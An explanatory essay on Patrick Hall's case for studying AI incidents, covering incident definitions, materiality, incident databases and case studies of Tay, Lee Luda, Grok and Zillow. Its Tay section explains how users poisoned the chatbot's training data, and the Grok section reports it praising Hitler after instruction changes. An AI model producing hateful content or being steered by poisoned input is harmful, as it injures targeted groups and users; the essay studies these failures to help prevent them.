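# Patrick Hall on AI incidents and learning from AI failures

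## Patrick Hall and the case for studying AI incidents

Patrick Hall is a data scientist who teaches at the George Washington University School of Business and works on the risks of artificial intelligence in commercial use. He argues that organisations should study the past failures of AI systems before building their own, much as the aviation industry studies crashes and near misses, and should plan for the failures that will still happen. He studies AI incidents, meaning any behaviour or outcome of an AI system that could cause harm, whether or not anyone attacked the system.

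Hall came to the subject from building machine-learning software. According to his *Curriculum vitae*, Hall worked at the analytics company SAS Institute from 2012 to 2016 and then at the software company H2O.ai until 2020, where he led work on tools that explain a model's predictions and test them for discrimination. He and the lawyer Andrew Burt founded BNH.AI, a Washington law firm that deals with the legal and technical risks of AI. On the podcast *Practical AI* in 2020, both men said they had come to think the remaining obstacles to machine learning were more legal and political than technical. Hall added that he had been collecting examples of AI failures for almost two years and saw one or two new ones a week.

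He left the firm in 2023 and has since taught at George Washington University. Its business school made him its first Chief AI Officer in November 2025 (GW School of Business, 2025). He does research in support of the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Since 2021 he has sat on the board of the Responsible AI Collaborative, the non-profit behind the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. The database credits him as a leading contributor of reports. Hall has earned part of his income advising companies on the risks he describes, so his arguments should be judged on their merits.

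### Why incidents are certain

Burt and Hall made an early case for studying AI incidents in *What to Do When AI Fails* (2020), an article for O'Reilly. They wrote it early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when no historical data resembled current conditions, an extreme case of what they call model decay. A payroll program gives the same answers year after year if nobody changes the code, but a predictive model becomes less accurate as new data drift away from the patterns it learned, even if its code is perfectly maintained. The probability of an incident therefore often rises over time.

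Burt and Hall also argue that AI systems are so much more complex than traditional software that engineers may find it nearly impossible to work out what went wrong, though they offer no measurements to support this. Predictive models are also wrong some of the time by nature, whereas a wrong result in ordinary software is usually a bug to remove. Burt and Hall concede that other large software systems can share these traits, so they are claiming a difference of degree.

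Incidents are almost certain when a system that sometimes makes errors is used heavily. If each decision has a small chance *p* of causing harm, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one harm in *n* decisions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With invented figures of one harmful error per 100,000 decisions and a million decisions, the expected number of harms is ten and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. Better engineering lowers *p* but does not bring it to zero. This is why Burt and Hall emphasise preparation, by which they mean monitoring, ways for people to appeal a decision, and a second check on dangerous outputs. An organisation that has foreseen a harm and limited it may need to do very little when it occurs.

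Burt and Hall had in mind predictive models, such as those that score loan applications or classify scans. The idea that error is built in applies most directly to today's language models. In a 2023 Fiddler interview, *Legal Frontiers of AI with Patrick Hall*, Hall said that hallucinations are simply errors, which occur because the system only predicts the next word and sometimes gets it wrong. This explanation is incomplete for current models, which developers also train on whether answers are correct and equip with search and code to check them. But a language model still generates text from probabilities and still makes errors, though less often than before.

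Complexity is an even bigger problem for large language models, which have billions of adjustable numbers. Burt and Hall recommended models that people can interpret, such as GA2M, which adds up the separate contributions of single inputs and pairs of inputs. That remedy is hard to apply here because nobody has built a capable language model that way.

Language models decay differently. Their training data stop at some date, after which their answers about prices, laws or office-holders go stale. Search can supply newer facts, and developers replace their models often. But when a firm replaces its model, other companies whose products run on it may see those products behave differently with no change in their own code. Hall's main worry about generative systems in 2023 was instead over-reliance, with people asking a fluent text generator for decisions that nobody trained it to make.

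### What counts as an incident

Burt and Hall write that an incident in conventional computing generally requires an attacker. They dropped that requirement for AI, defining an incident as "any behavior by the model with the potential to cause harm, expected or not". Three years later, in *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications*, Hall, Curtis and Pandey (2023) loosely defined it as "any outcome of the system that could cause harm", with examples ranging from a security robot falling down the stairs of a shopping mall to a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. The change from the model's behaviour to the system's outcome is small but useful, because harm can also come from a data feed, an interface or an employee who trusts a score too much.

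The AI Incident Database uses a stricter definition. Its current rules, set out in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), define an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors file a danger that has not yet led to such an event separately, as an "issue". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, called the definition "eventy". An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, a dangerous robot's behaviour qualifies if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and stops.

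The definitions differ in how they classify Burt and Hall's own example, a model that looks for tumours in medical images. If testers find that the model overlooks one type of tumour, that is already an incident under the 2020 wording, but the database classes it as an "issue". If a patient goes home untreated because of a miss, all three definitions apply. If a radiologist catches the miss, both of Hall's definitions still apply, but the database's editors would probably leave it out if the radiologist's check was part of the planned procedure. They treat operators and workflows as parts of the AI system, so the check would count as a built-in safeguard that worked. An organisation that prepares better will therefore have fewer incidents that qualify for the database.

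Each definition suits its purpose, because a company that watches its own systems wants a warning before anyone gets hurt, while a public archive records events that have already happened. Hall has not always used the broad sense. In *Responsible Machine Learning*, Hall, Gill and Cox (2020) reserved the word "incident" for failures and attacks that "spiral out of control". Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago (2023) report in *When Artificial Intelligence Fails* that Hall told them an incident in the AI Incident Tracker, his own earlier list, meant an identifiable event or series of events.

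### Failures, attacks and abuses

In 2020 Burt and Hall divided incidents into attacks, in which someone manipulates a system or steals from it, and failures, which come from accident, negligence or unforeseeable outside events. Deepfakes, realistic forgeries of a person's face or voice, are hard to place in this scheme. BNH.AI's incident-response checklist, *AI IR Checklist Identification*, lists them under attacks, and lists "off-label" use, meaning use for a purpose the makers did not intend, under failures. A deepfake that fools a face-recognition system is an attack on AI, but when a fraudster rings a pensioner with a cloned voice, the target is a person and the voice generator has worked properly.

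By 2023, Hall, Curtis and Pandey had redrawn the diagram with a third class, abuses, in which people use AI to do harm. They mention hackers who use AI to make ordinary attacks more efficient and authoritarian governments that use it for ethnic profiling. Atherton and McGregor use nearly the same division (misuse, failure and security) and let one event fall under several headings, which is sensible because incidents often have more than one cause.

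Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, responded to the 2020 article by asking what an incident is when a system does what its makers built it to do. He pointed to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began to post racist messages, and called this the AI "performing as designed".

Burt and Hall answer him, at least in their definition, with the words "expected or not". Their test is potential harm, whether or not the system departed from its design. They also needed the phrase for their own argument, because they regard wrong predictions as an expected feature of machine learning, and a definition limited to unexpected behavior would leave out much of what worries them. Oddly, they describe their framework as aligned with that of other researchers, who spoke of "undesired or unexpected behavior". That wording is narrower because it leaves out harm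 that the owner both foresaw and wanted.

Downes's point still counts somewhat against the classes. A system that hurts people exactly as its owner intends has not failed or been attacked, and "abuse" is an odd word for the use it was built for. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives such cases their own class, "harm by design", alongside misuse, attacks and failures.

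The answer to Downes also has a drawback. If expected errors count, every wrong output that could hurt someone is an incident, and a busy system may produce such outputs daily. Burt and Hall accept this broad definition, but they then need a way to tell which incidents matter.

### Materiality and the Hand rule

Materiality, a concept borrowed from model risk management, is the probability of a model error multiplied by its impact. Model risk management is the practice by which banks document, test, monitor and independently review their models.

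Consider the tumour model again, with numbers invented for the purpose. It misses 10 patients in 10,000, a probability of 0.001, and each miss does harm worth $500,000 on average. Materiality is 0.001 × $500,000, or $500 per patient screened. The hospital then adds a second review, which catches 8 of the 10 misses in time to prevent any harm. The model is no better than before and still misses 10. But only 2 of those misses now do damage, so the average impact of a miss falls to a fifth, $100,000, and materiality falls with it to $100 per patient. (One could instead keep the impact at $500,000 and cut the probability to 2 in 10,000. The result is the same, as long as nobody makes both corrections at once.)

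Materiality falls to a fifth only if the caught misses are as serious as the uncaught ones. Burt and Hall mention a real tumour model that performed well overall but consistently missed a rare, aggressive cancer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the two cases the reviewers also overlook are cancers of that kind and cost $1.5 million each, while the other eight cost $250,000 each. Review then reduces the average loss across all ten misses from $500,000 to $300,000, so materiality drops by only 40 per cent.

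The Hand rule, named after the American judge Learned Hand, also accounts for the cost of care. In the version in *JOLT Digest*, a Harvard publication on law and technology, a party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the gravity of the loss. P × L has the same structure as materiality. In the first version of the example, the second review reduces expected loss by $400 per patient, so a hospital that skipped it would look negligent if the review cost $50 per patient, but not if it cost $600. Hall, Curtis and Pandey use the rule more loosely, as a guide to an incident's severity, which increases with the loss and decreases with the care operators took to limit it. They would devote most human review to the systems with the highest materiality and let those with the lowest through with minimal checks.

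All of this assumes that someone can assign a number to both factors, which is hard for rare harms and contentious when the loss is a life. Some legal scholars prefer tests of negligence that do not rely on economics.

### Incidents as an "apolitical motivator"

Hall also favours building on incidents because they can motivate people who disagree about values. Hall, Curtis and Pandey write that views on discrimination and privacy differ with culture and politics, and that a team may never agree on them, but may agree quite easily that it does not want to cause an embarrassing, expensive or dangerous accident. They therefore call incidents an "apolitical motivator" for responsible development. Hall told Fiddler in an interview that this was how he got into the subject. He had found that people's ideas of fairness were often unworkable inside large organisations, and could turn out to be mutually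 exclusive once expressed mathematically. By contrast, he thought that whether money was lost or people were hurt was not really debatable.

Rodrigues and colleagues encountered a dispute that tests this claim. They interviewed people behind four incident databases, including Hall, and asked why the databases paid so little attention to human rights. One concern raised in the interviews was that a human rights lens might scare off the intended audience, mainly developers. Rodrigues and colleagues do not say who raised it, so it cannot be attributed to Hall, though it fits his reasoning closely. They "do not fully agree" with the concern. They think that describing an incident as a rights violation, where it is one, would bring in the human rights community and help developers understand what their systems do to people.

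The disagreement is partly about labels, because incident records already cover rights violations. Atherton and McGregor count interference with civil liberties as harm, and CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* includes violations of human and civil rights among its categories. A database can record a rights violation without a human rights label, and an advocate can add the label later.

The harder problem for Hall is that some of his own examples depend on a view of what is fair. On *Practical AI* he sorted the incidents he had tracked into four groups: discrimination, which was probably the largest, then privacy, security, and decisions that people had no way to appeal. People can agree that a car crashed whatever their politics, but to say that a lending model discriminated, they need some idea of what fair lending would have looked like. The focus on incidents was meant to avoid that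 argument. Hall could reply that a team can fear a lawsuit or bad press without settling what fairness is. That is probably true of many teams, although his evidence is his own experience, and neither he nor Rodrigues and colleagues compared how developers respond to the two framings. It also means that the motive depends on how likely the team is to be exposed, so it is weakest when the people harmed have no access to a lawyer or a reporter.

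## Catalogues of incidents and what can be counted in them

Hall's own catalogue, the AI Incident Tracker, was a bulleted list of links on the code-sharing site GitHub. It listed news articles by publication date, and anyone could propose an addition. Rodrigues and colleagues counted 251 incidents in it, and Hall told them he kept it mainly to help developers and data scientists learn from past mistakes. It appears to have received no additions after June 2021.

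By then developers had a better tool, the AI Incident Database, which the machine-learning researcher Sean McGregor began in late 2018 and launched in November 2020. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups, funded it. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2021) named Hall's tracker as one of four earlier lists. McGregor admired the lists but thought they were hard to use, because developers had to page through links to find anything relevant. None was comprehensive, and each reflected one person's view of what mattered. McGregor also thanked Hall, among others, for collecting incidents for the new database.

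The database gives each event a number and files every article about it under that number. Incident 3, for example, began with 18 reports on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The writers disagreed about how far the technology was to blame. McGregor took the numbering from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a register of software security flaws that lets everyone refer to a flaw by the same name. Users can also search the full text of the reports.

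Funding passed from the Partnership on AI to the Responsible AI Collaborative in 2022, and the Collaborative has relied on grants. Hall is one of three voting members of its board, according to the AI Incident Database, and McGregor is executive director. Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, does most of the daily work. He has contributed 902 new incidents, and anonymous submitters have contributed the next largest total, 156. He and Hall also co-edit the GitHub collection that contains the old tracker.

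The database held 583 incidents in November 2023 and 962 in March 2025. By the end of July 2026, its numbering had reached 1618, after editors added 148 incidents in three months (Atherton, 2026).

Totals from different catalogues are hard to compare. Rodrigues and colleagues surveyed four catalogues. The largest, a British repository called AIAAIC, had almost 1,200 entries in November 2023, about twice as many as the AI Incident Database, but it also counts controversies, faulty datasets and whole systems. Another, Where in the World Is AI, mixed helpful uses of AI with harmful ones and has since gone offline. None of the four set out a detailed procedure for contesting an entry, which matters to a company that thinks an entry relies on an inaccurate newspaper story.

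### Searching for a precedent

In their O'Reilly book, Hall and his co-authors advise development teams to search the database for systems like the one they are planning. They regard an incident caused by a similar system as one of the strongest signs that the new one could cause one too, and they say the team should then stop and think much harder about what it is doing.

McGregor's 2021 paper gives an example of how this might work. A social network is about to launch automatic translation, and its risk officer searches for "translate". The results include the case of a user whom police arrested after his post saying "good morning" was mistranslated as "attack them". The risk officer learns that engineers cannot rule out such mistakes, but that clearly labelling the text as machine-translated reduces the danger.

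The search is useful because it turns up harms that the team might never have imagined, but it does not show how likely they are. A widely used technology will have more matches because more people use it, and by now almost any team planning a chatbot will find one. The details of a match are therefore more useful than its existence. Finding no match is weak reassurance, since the system may be new or its failures may be a kind that reporters never hear about. Hall and his co-authors partly allow for this by pairing the search with an exercise where the team imagines who could be hurt, how and when.

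There is little evidence on whether the method prevents harm. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, cite a trial in an undergraduate machine-learning course, where using the database improved students' understanding of AI harms and their sense of urgency. That is encouraging, but it concerns students' attitudes. Hall offers no data on whether teams that search the database later cause fewer incidents.

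### Counting incidents by type

Hall's law firm, BNH.AI, also used public incidents to ask which types of failure were most frequent. Hall, Curtis and Pandey (2023), in *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications*, reproduce the firm's chart of 169 incidents that became public between 1988 and 1 February 2021. They conclude from it that bias incidents "appear to be some of the most common AI incidents", but give no percentage in their text.

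BNH.AI's analysis was qualitative, so someone had to judge which type each incident belonged to, and people judge differently. The database's editors describe this problem in a 2025 paper, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues). Researchers at CSET, who classified entries by type of harm, refined their definitions and examples several times, which reduced but did not eliminate disagreement between annotators. Some incidents also belong to more than one type. Hall and his co-authors treat the chatbot Tay as both an attack and a case of discrimination, so each type's share of the incidents depends on whether the analyst counts such cases once or twice.

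Uneven reporting is a bigger problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lending models wrongly reject 1,000 applicants in a year and 1 per cent of these rejections reach the news. In the same year, delivery robots hit 100 pedestrians, and 20 per cent of the collisions reach the news. The catalogue then has 10 records of wrongful rejection and 20 of collisions. Collisions make up two-thirds of the records but only about 9 per cent of the failures.

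Even a complete catalogue would not give a failure rate, because it leaves out the times nothing went wrong. If the lending models made 100,000 decisions, they failed once in 100. If the robots made a million trips, they failed once in 10,000. In that case the lending models were a hundred times more likely to fail on each use, even though they have half as many records. This also makes a catalogue less useful for estimating materiality. A team can learn from past incidents how bad the impact might be, but it has to estimate the probability by testing and monitoring its own system.

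It is hard to say which way reporting distorts the count of bias incidents. A rejected applicant seldom knows how the model scored anyone else, so many cases of discrimination must go unnoticed. But journalists have at times taken a particular interest in the subject. The AI Incident Database's analysis of its own reports shows that racism and sexism in search engines dominated the sparse coverage of the early years. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent between 2015 and 2018, and then coverage of robot incidents fell sharply. The analysis attributes this fall to a shift in journalists' focus, which is plausible, though news reports alone cannot rule out a real fall in robot accidents.

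The editors' choices also affect the counts. Atherton warns that the 2026 additions include a cluster of reports from Kosovo, because editors sometimes work through one subject or a backlog of old stories. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound, and suspect that the number reflects the interests of a few editors. Almost all the reports are in English.

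The number of articles about an incident also doesn't reliably measure public interest in it, although McGregor had hoped in 2021 that it would. One prolific submitter often adds most of the articles. Richards and colleagues heard from one such submitter, who said they stopped looking when new articles no longer added anything interesting or when they ran out of time.

Counts also depend on what an analyst treats as one incident. The Dutch tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database has one entry for the scandal, but Paeth and colleagues point out that the harm to each family could be treated as a separate incident. Counted that way, incidents of discrimination would far outnumber nearly everything else in the database.

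The mix of incidents has changed a lot since BNH.AI did its count. According to TIME, reports of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use of AI, mostly for scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which is separate from Hall's list, classifies 51 per cent of the incidents in the database as intentional. The most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. Hall's conclusion about bias therefore describes the public record up to early 2021. The newer figures don't show that lending or hiring models have become fairer, since reports of discrimination may have fallen only because reporters were busy with deepfakes.

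### What news reports leave out

Developers who find a relevant incident usually want to know its cause, which news reports rarely explain. Turri and Dzombak, in *Why We Need to Know More*, compared the information that three public databases record. They borrow a distinction from biology between observable characteristics and the underlying factors that produce them. The databases mostly record observable characteristics, such as the date, place, industry and harm. To find a cause, an engineer may need the system's inputs and outputs, its training and test data, and a log of when somebody changed the data or retrained the model.

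One car might crash because it braked for no reason, and another of the same model because it misread a stop sign. If both reports record only that the car was driving itself and crashed, someone using the database cannot tell the two faults apart.

The database's managers tried to get this information from the companies. *Introducing AI Incident Responses* (Schwartz, 2022) announced a scheme modelled on computer security, where organisations often publish accounts of attacks on their own systems. Richards and colleagues examined the results as of March 2025, when the database held 4,743 reports. Editors had tagged 163 of them, spread over 48 incidents, as responses. Only five were official statements from a developer or deployer that met the database's own definition, and no company appeared to have submitted one directly. In one of the five, the operator of a security robot reported on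 its collision with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies said they meant to learn from the incidents, but gave no details of what they had learned or would do differently.

Richards and colleagues conclude that the database has fallen short of its original purpose, which was to help developers avoid each other's technical mistakes. They think it is more useful as a record of how companies, victims and lawmakers respond to harm. Their best example is a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where fake nude images of female students circulated in 2023. Readers can learn from the reports without knowing which image generator was involved, because the reports trace events from a letter between parents, through the school's response and a police investigation, to the reintroduction of a bill in Congress.

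Their statistical findings are weaker. Cases in which the same company built and ran the system make up 45 per cent of all incidents but only 33 per cent of those with a tagged response, even though there is no doubt about who should answer. Cases in which neither the developer nor the deployer is known, most of them deepfakes, make up 9.4 per cent of all incidents and 29 per cent of those with a response. But that 29 per cent is only 14 of 48 incidents, and the "responses" came from victims, legislators and other people who were not responsible, because editors had stretched the tag beyond its definition. The figures suggest that deepfakes provoke a strong public reaction, but they are little evidence of whether an identifiable company is more or less likely to account for itself.

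Richards and colleagues also suggest that organisations get better treatment than individual users. Microsoft responded to the Tay affair with a blog post, but when Microsoft harmed an organisation, it opened an official inquiry within a month. The researchers call the evidence tentative, and a few cases that differ in many other ways cannot establish this.

The editors' paper, published slightly earlier in 2025, responds to the general complaint about missing causes. Paeth and colleagues, who include McGregor and thank Hall for years of discussion, accept that much of the information is missing but argue that some of it would be missing under any reporting system. A company may not have kept adequate logs, or a customer may have modified the model. Saying that an AI system caused a harm also implies that the harm would not have happened without it, which nobody can observe. They point out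 that similar uncertainty has not stopped incident reporting in aviation or computer security.

Their remedy is to record the uncertainty. Under one of the database's classification schemes, called Goals, Methods and Failures, an expert suggests a technical cause, marks it as "known" or "potential", and attaches the supporting passage from the news report. Other experts can later upgrade or downgrade the label. Richards and colleagues write that no incident has speculative labels from experts, but they seem to have overlooked this scheme. The editors' paper counts 188 incidents classified under it, though that was only about a quarter of the incidents at the time. A cause marked "potential" is still a guess, which may be enough to suggest a useful test to a developer but not to diagnose the original failure.

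### The comparison with aviation

Both Hall and McGregor take aviation as their model. McGregor's 2021 paper credits the industry's shared database with part of its improvement in safety and cites an 81-fold fall in deaths since 1970, adjusted for passenger miles flown. The Partnership on AI's launch announcement, *When AI Systems Fail*, gives the fall as eightyfold and leaves out this important adjustment. Aviation can calculate a rate because airlines know how far people fly, but nobody has a comparable figure for the use of AI. The fall also reflects decades of better equipment and training, so it does not measure the effect of incident records alone.

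Investigators also make a large difference. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board examines accidents and publishes its findings. A separate system has collected over a million confidential reports from pilots, mechanics and other staff, many of whom would presumably not have reported under their own names. The AI Incident Database has neither investigators with access to the AI systems nor comparable reporting from insiders. When official investigators examine an AI failure, the results are much more detailed. Richards and colleagues cite a study of the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car, whose author identified 24 sources of risk from public reports, including official investigations.

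Aircraft are also more alike than AI systems. Turri and Dzombak note that failures in older fields often come from a faulty component that many machines share, whereas AI failures have tended to depend on the particular system and setting. That was fair in 2022 but is less true now, because thousands of products run on a few language models, and a flaw in a model can appear in every product that uses it. AI has become more like aviation in this respect, which strengthens the case for companies to share what they find.

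Companies have mostly not shared their incident records. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that the database was meant to be one of many, with companies and governments contributing their own records, but that this has not happened as hoped. McGregor blames legal liability. A company that writes a frank account of how its product hurt someone may have to hand it to that person's lawyers. The risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits pending.

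Governments could collect the records instead, but this would create evidence against powerful companies, and legal duties to report so far cover only the most serious cases. McGregor advises governments to start with attacks on AI systems, because officials and companies already cooperate on computer security. Governments also have their own interest in recording failures because they use AI extensively, according to slides about the database on NIST's website.

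McGregor wants AI to adopt aviation's "blameless" culture, in which people report mistakes because they expect the system to prevent a repeat rather than punish them. This is hard to reconcile with other uses of the same records. Richards and colleagues value the AI Incident Database because it shows who has escaped responsibility. Hall hopes the prospect of an embarrassing or expensive incident will make developers more careful, but it also gives their employers a reason to keep the details secret. Aviation eases the conflict by keeping confidential reports apart from public investigations, while the AI Incident Database has to use the same news stories for both purposes.

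McGregor proposes that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could make a company's own products safer, but other developers will learn nothing from the incidents unless the company also publishes the requirements.

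## Single failures as case studies, from Tay to Zillow

Catalogue entries seldom explain why a system failed, so Hall also teaches from a few failures described in more detail. Hall, Curtis and Pandey end each of the first five chapters of *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* with a case. The chapter on risk management ends with Zillow, an American property website that lost hundreds of millions of dollars buying houses. The chapter on explaining models ends with an algorithm used to grade students, and the one on debugging with a death caused by an autonomous vehicle. The chapter on bias ends with a contest in which Twitter rewarded outsiders for finding bias in its software. The chapter on security ends with evasion attacks, in which someone disguises an input so that a model produces the wrong output.

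Hall assigns all five chapters in his university course on responsible machine learning, according to the course outline, *GWU rml*, so students learn about most of the cases alongside the techniques they illustrate. In June 2023 he added a lecture on language models, illustrated with headlines about past incidents involving them, according to the change log on his GitHub account (jphall663, 2023). Students at the university's business school have also analysed incidents in bulk, and the AI Incident Database published their work in 2024 and 2025.

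His talks use cases more briefly. According to its abstract, *What To Do When AI Fails* (2021) reviews public incidents to illustrate common ways AI fails. In a talk from late 2023, *Risk Management for LLMs*, Hall said he showed developers such incidents to stop them repeating the mistakes, not to shame anyone. Many of the chatbot incidents on his slide had arisen in very long sessions, so he asked why anyone needed a three-week chat with a chatbot and suggested that developers limit session length.

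None of the book's five cases is about generative AI, but most of Hall's recent public examples are. His *Curriculum vitae* lists press comments on errors in Google's AI search summaries in 2024 and on the chatbot Grok in 2025. A training course he offers professionals, *ASRC AI Ethics Technical Training Course*, covers language models and the new risks of AI agents. He still covers the older kind of model too, since the five chapters remain on the university reading list.

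### Tay and the chatbots that followed

Hall's favourite example of a repeated failure begins with Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within hours, Tay was praising Hitler and calling the Holocaust an invention (The Intercept, 2025). Hall and his co-authors write in their O'Reilly book that Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours and 96,000 tweets.

Hall and his co-authors explain Tay's failure as data poisoning. Users sent Tay racist and sexual messages, its learning system added them to its training data, and Tay began producing similar messages. Microsoft had prepared fixed replies on some contentious subjects, but they did not cover enough. Hall and his co-authors stress that Tay's designers were world-class experts with plenty of money, so a team cannot assume that talent will protect it.

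NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes Tay slightly differently, as a chatbot that users "baited" into racist statements. The difference affects how an engineer would fix the problem. If Tay learned to make such statements from users, the remedy is to stop it learning from unchecked messages. If users could provoke an offensive reply without retraining Tay, Microsoft also needed to check Tay's posts before they went out. Both may have happened, and we can't tell from a news story how much each contributed.

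The book's second example is Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The company Scatter Lab launched it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. It attracted more than 750,000 users in under a month, along with complaints that it used racist, homophobic and ableist language. Hall and his co-authors write that it repeated many of Tay's most obvious failures because of hype and a failure to think through the risks. In the 2023 talk, Hall added Neuro-sama, an AI character that broadcasts on the streaming site Twitch, as another repeat. He said these systems were very similar in their toxic content, their privacy violations and the humanlike appearance their makers had given them.

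South Korea's privacy regulator investigated Lee Luda, and its findings support only part of this. In April 2021 the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $92,900, for eight violations of privacy law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports that Scatter Lab had trained the chatbot on 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people, without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. These were private conversations from the messaging app KakaoTalk that people had given to two other Scatter Lab services. The company relied on a line in those services' terms about "new service development", but the regulator ruled that users could not have guessed from it that their messages would be used to train a chatbot.

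Jo lists further violations in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Scatter Lab processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent, collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent, and kept the data of former users. It also published 1,431 messages on GitHub that contained first names and locations.

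Offensive speech set off the controversy, but the regulator did not list it among the violations. A privacy regulator had no reason to rule on offensive speech, so the omission does not refute Hall. But the regulator's account of how Lee Luda worked suggests a different cause. It said the chatbot chose its replies from 100 million messages that women in their twenties had written to other people. On this description, Lee Luda could say something offensive because a real person had once typed it, even if no user had tried to corrupt the system. Users did abuse the chatbot, as Hwang reported at the time in *'AI Iruda' Developer, "Considering Temporary Service Suspension"... Statement Scheduled for This Afternoon*, but the regulator did not find that they had retrained it.

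The privacy comparison is weaker still. Tay's notoriety came from what it posted in public, and neither the book nor the talk identifies a privacy violation by Tay that resembles the use of private messages without consent. A Scatter Lab engineer who had studied Tay would have learned to expect hostile users and to check replies before sending them. The engineer would have learned nothing about consent, which is what the company paid for. (Hall also said in the talk that Lee Luda ran on Kakao. That was where the training data came from, and users talked to it on Messenger.)

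In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic stereotypes. Hall told NPR that such episodes are a chronic problem with chatbots that rely on machine learning, and that a change to Grok's instructions seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic material from its training data. NPR pointed to an instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. A few days later xAI gave its own explanation in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). The company said it had run ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see which part makes the difference. It blamed three lines of the instructions, including one to reply "just like a human". The line NPR had pointed to was not among them.

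This is the company's own account, but its evidence of cause is better than any available for Tay, because xAI could run Grok with and without each line of its instructions. Reporters could only see that an instruction had changed shortly before the posts began. Hall's general diagnosis holds up well, since the trigger was in the instructions.

The three chatbots produced the same kind of offensive speech for different reasons. Tay apparently absorbed it from users, Lee Luda drew on a store of old messages, and Grok followed its maker's instructions. Stopping a chatbot from learning from its users might have prevented Tay's failure, but not the problem xAI found in Grok. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, made a similar point in the university's *Grok controversies raise questions about moderating, regulating AI content*, saying that Grok's technology differed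 from Tay's but the problem of moderating hate speech was much the same. Hall is right that the hazard repeats, and a team should test for it before any public release, but his claim is a much less reliable guide to the cause.

### How Zillow lost money on houses

Zillow is best known for the Zestimate, an algorithm's estimate of what a house is worth. In 2018 the company began buying houses to renovate and resell at a profit, a business called iBuying. Hall and colleagues base their account largely on Bloomberg's reporting. At first, local estate agents priced each property, Zillow combined their figures with the Zestimate, and a team of experts checked every offer. Zillow soon phased out the experts to make offers faster.

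In early 2021 house prices rose quickly and the Zestimate did not keep up. Zillow reportedly intervened to make its offers more attractive, and began buying nearly 10,000 homes a quarter. It could not renovate and sell them at that rate, even though it increased its staff by 45 per cent and brought in many contractors. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

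Zillow stopped making offers on homes in October and at first blamed a shortage of labour. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow then tried to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. On 2 November it announced that it would close the home-buying business.

Hall and his co-authors say that Zillow wrote down its inventory by over $500 million and laid off about 2,000 people, a quarter of the company. The first figure combines a write-down of about $304 million that Zillow Group (2021) reported for the third quarter with another $240 million to $265 million it expected to lose in the fourth, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. The second matches a quarter of the roughly 8,000 employees that the Inquirer counted, but Michigan Public put the workforce at just over 6,400, a quarter of which would be about 1,600.

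### The four lessons

The first lesson is to validate a model with domain experts. Zillow had access to excellent knowledge of property markets but removed it from the buying process. Hall and his co-authors cite a later Bloomberg report that the company told its pricing experts to stop questioning the algorithms, and they think this "may have proven fatal".

The second is to forecast how the system could fail. The authors do not expect a company to foresee a pandemic, but they think Zillow's leaders should have asked what would happen if renovation costs doubled, or what it would cost to overpay by 2 per cent for six months. At $400,000 a home and 10,000 homes a quarter, Zillow would spend about $8 billion in six months, so overpaying by 2 per cent would cost roughly $160 million. This estimate would have shown the board how much it could lose, even if it still chose to take the risk.

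The third lesson concerns governance. When Zillow began to buy houses with its own money on the strength of its algorithms, their errors mattered much more because they now cost the company money directly, yet it appears to have reduced human oversight. The authors recommend the arrangement common in large consumer lenders, where a separate risk team reports to the board, has its own budget, and can stop a model from going into use. They say they do not know whether Zillow had such a team, only that nobody stopped the programme before the losses became very large.

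The last lesson is that AI incidents occur at scale, so a company should watch for failure and rehearse its response. An algorithm that overvalues houses can repeat the mistake across the country, while an estate agent can misprice only so many in a week. The paper's phrase "hundreds of homes per day" is a little too high, since 9,680 homes in a quarter is about 105 a day, but that is still far too many for anyone to notice the problem one house at a time.

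They also write that this "looks like a $30 billion AI incident". The number comes from Zillow's share price, which fell from around $120 in June 2021 to about $40 nearly a year later. They had already conceded that iBuying could not explain the whole fall, so it is odd to attribute the full amount to the incident. The amount also looks too high, since Zillow had roughly 250 million shares and a fall of $80 a share comes to about $20 billion. The company's reported and expected losses, of $544 million to $569 million, are a much better measure of what the house buying cost, though they leave out the harm to the people who lost their jobs.

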